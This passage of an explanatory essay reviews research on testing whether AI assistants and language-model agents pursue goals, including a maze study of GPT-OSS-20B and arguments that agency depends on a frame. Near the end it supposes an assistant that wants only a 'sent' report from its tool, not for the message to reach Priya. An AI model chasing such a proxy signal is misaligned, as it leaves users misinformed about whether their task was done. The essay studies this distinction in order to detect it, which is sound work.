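Woo and colleagues found that a model's next step could also depend on where in the conversation it received advice about an error, even when the wording stayed the same. This is some evidence against the model having a stable goal, because where the advice appears doesn't affect the best way to reach Priya.

### Looking for the goal inside

The most direct successor to this work, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), also examines what happens inside the model. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had to find its way to a goal square in mazes of various sizes. Reflecting or rotating a maze did not significantly affect its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key every time. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in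 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. An assistant might similarly open the calendar for a request that has nothing to do with meetings.

They then trained a separate program to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The reconstruction was blurry and showed only roughly where the model and the goal were. On average, though, about 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the reconstructed one. Many of the failures therefore look like sensible actions based on false beliefs. If an assistant stops after a failed text, a similar method might show whether it "thinks" that Priya already knows.

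The evidence is incomplete. The researchers could read the maze from a single layer of the network, but altering one layer at a time didn't change the model's moves. They had to alter all the layers at once, so it is unclear whether the model uses the information in the form in which they found it.

Other researchers look for consistency instead of better predictions. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes checking whether a system's internal changes fit an interpretation in which it updates its beliefs and acts optimally on them. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) use a rubric based on American case law and philosophy. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the rubric rates purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence. Purely reactive behaviour gets the lowest rating for purpose.

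The table applies the main tests to two assistants. When a text message fails to send, the conventional assistant sends it again, while the model-driven one usually finds another way to deliver the message. None of these research teams tested a voice assistant.

| Test | Conventional assistant | Model-driven assistant | Inferred or measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues: does a goal or a rule explain the behaviour better? | Device | Agent, if it copes with several kinds of failure | Both inferred |
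| Kenton and colleagues: would it adapt if its actions had different effects? | Only together with its developers | Yes, if adapting within a conversation counts; otherwise only together with its training | Both inferred |
| MacDermott and colleagues: how far does a goal beat chance as a predictor? | High for ordinary requests, near zero in an outage | Above zero in both | Both inferred |
| Everitt and colleagues: does it use the abilities it has? | Unclear, because its code can't get from a failed text to an email | Partly | Inferred for assistants; measured for 2025 language models with toy blocks |
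| Arghal and colleagues: do its actions fit its internal picture of the situation? | Trivially, because developers defined the record it acts on | Largely | Inferred for assistants; measured for one language model in mazes |

### Does the answer depend on the frame?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no test can find out whether a system is an agent without assumptions that the test itself doesn't justify. They start from four conditions, based largely on those of Barandiaran and colleagues, and argue that each depends on a choice:

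- **A boundary.** One can count a stick as part of the person who holds it or as part of the surroundings.
- **Being the source of its actions.** Whether a causal model contains an agent can depend on which variables the researcher includes.
- **A goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C could have the goal of doing so. To dismiss such goals as meaningless, one needs a further principle, such as Dennett's test of usefulness.
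- **Adapting.** A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs adapts in one sense and never changes in another.

Together, these choices make up a "reference frame", and Abel and colleagues call them arbitrary. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave an exact definition of a frame and a formal proof to later work.

They are right that the tests depend on such choices. Orseau and colleagues got a different result when they allowed for changes of goal. MacDermott and colleagues' score requires a list of effects to consider, and Everitt and colleagues' score requires dividing the task into parts. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a decision depends on the variables in the model.

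But a measurement can depend on a frame of reference and still be objective within it. A passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 kilometres an hour relative to the ground, and neither figure is a matter of opinion. Similarly, once we draw the boundary to include a handler but not its developers, anyone who runs the test will find that the handler doesn't change its behaviour when texts stop reaching people.

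The purpose of the question can determine the frame, so the choice need not be arbitrary. Someone who wants to leave an assistant alone overnight needs to know what it will do while its developers are asleep, so the developers belong outside the boundary. They belong inside it if the question is whether the product will still work next year. The argument therefore defeats the claim that an assistant is or isn't an agent independently of any frame. The tests are still usable, provided researchers state their assumptions and check whether the result holds under other reasonable ones.

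Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their reasons is that goals can be more or less specific. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry, and its path through the maze may be the same in each case. An assistant that texts Priya might likewise be trying to inform her, to get the word "sent" back from the tool, or to satisfy the user.

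Researchers can separate some of these goals by creating situations in which they conflict. For example, the tool could report "sent" while the calendar showed that Priya's phone was off. An assistant that wanted only the report would stop there, while one that wanted her to know would try something else. Some finer distinctions will always remain untested, such as whether it wants Priya to know or merely to have no excuse for not knowing. But for someone deciding whether to rely on the assistant, the difference between wanting a "sent" report and wanting Priya to be informed probably matters much more.
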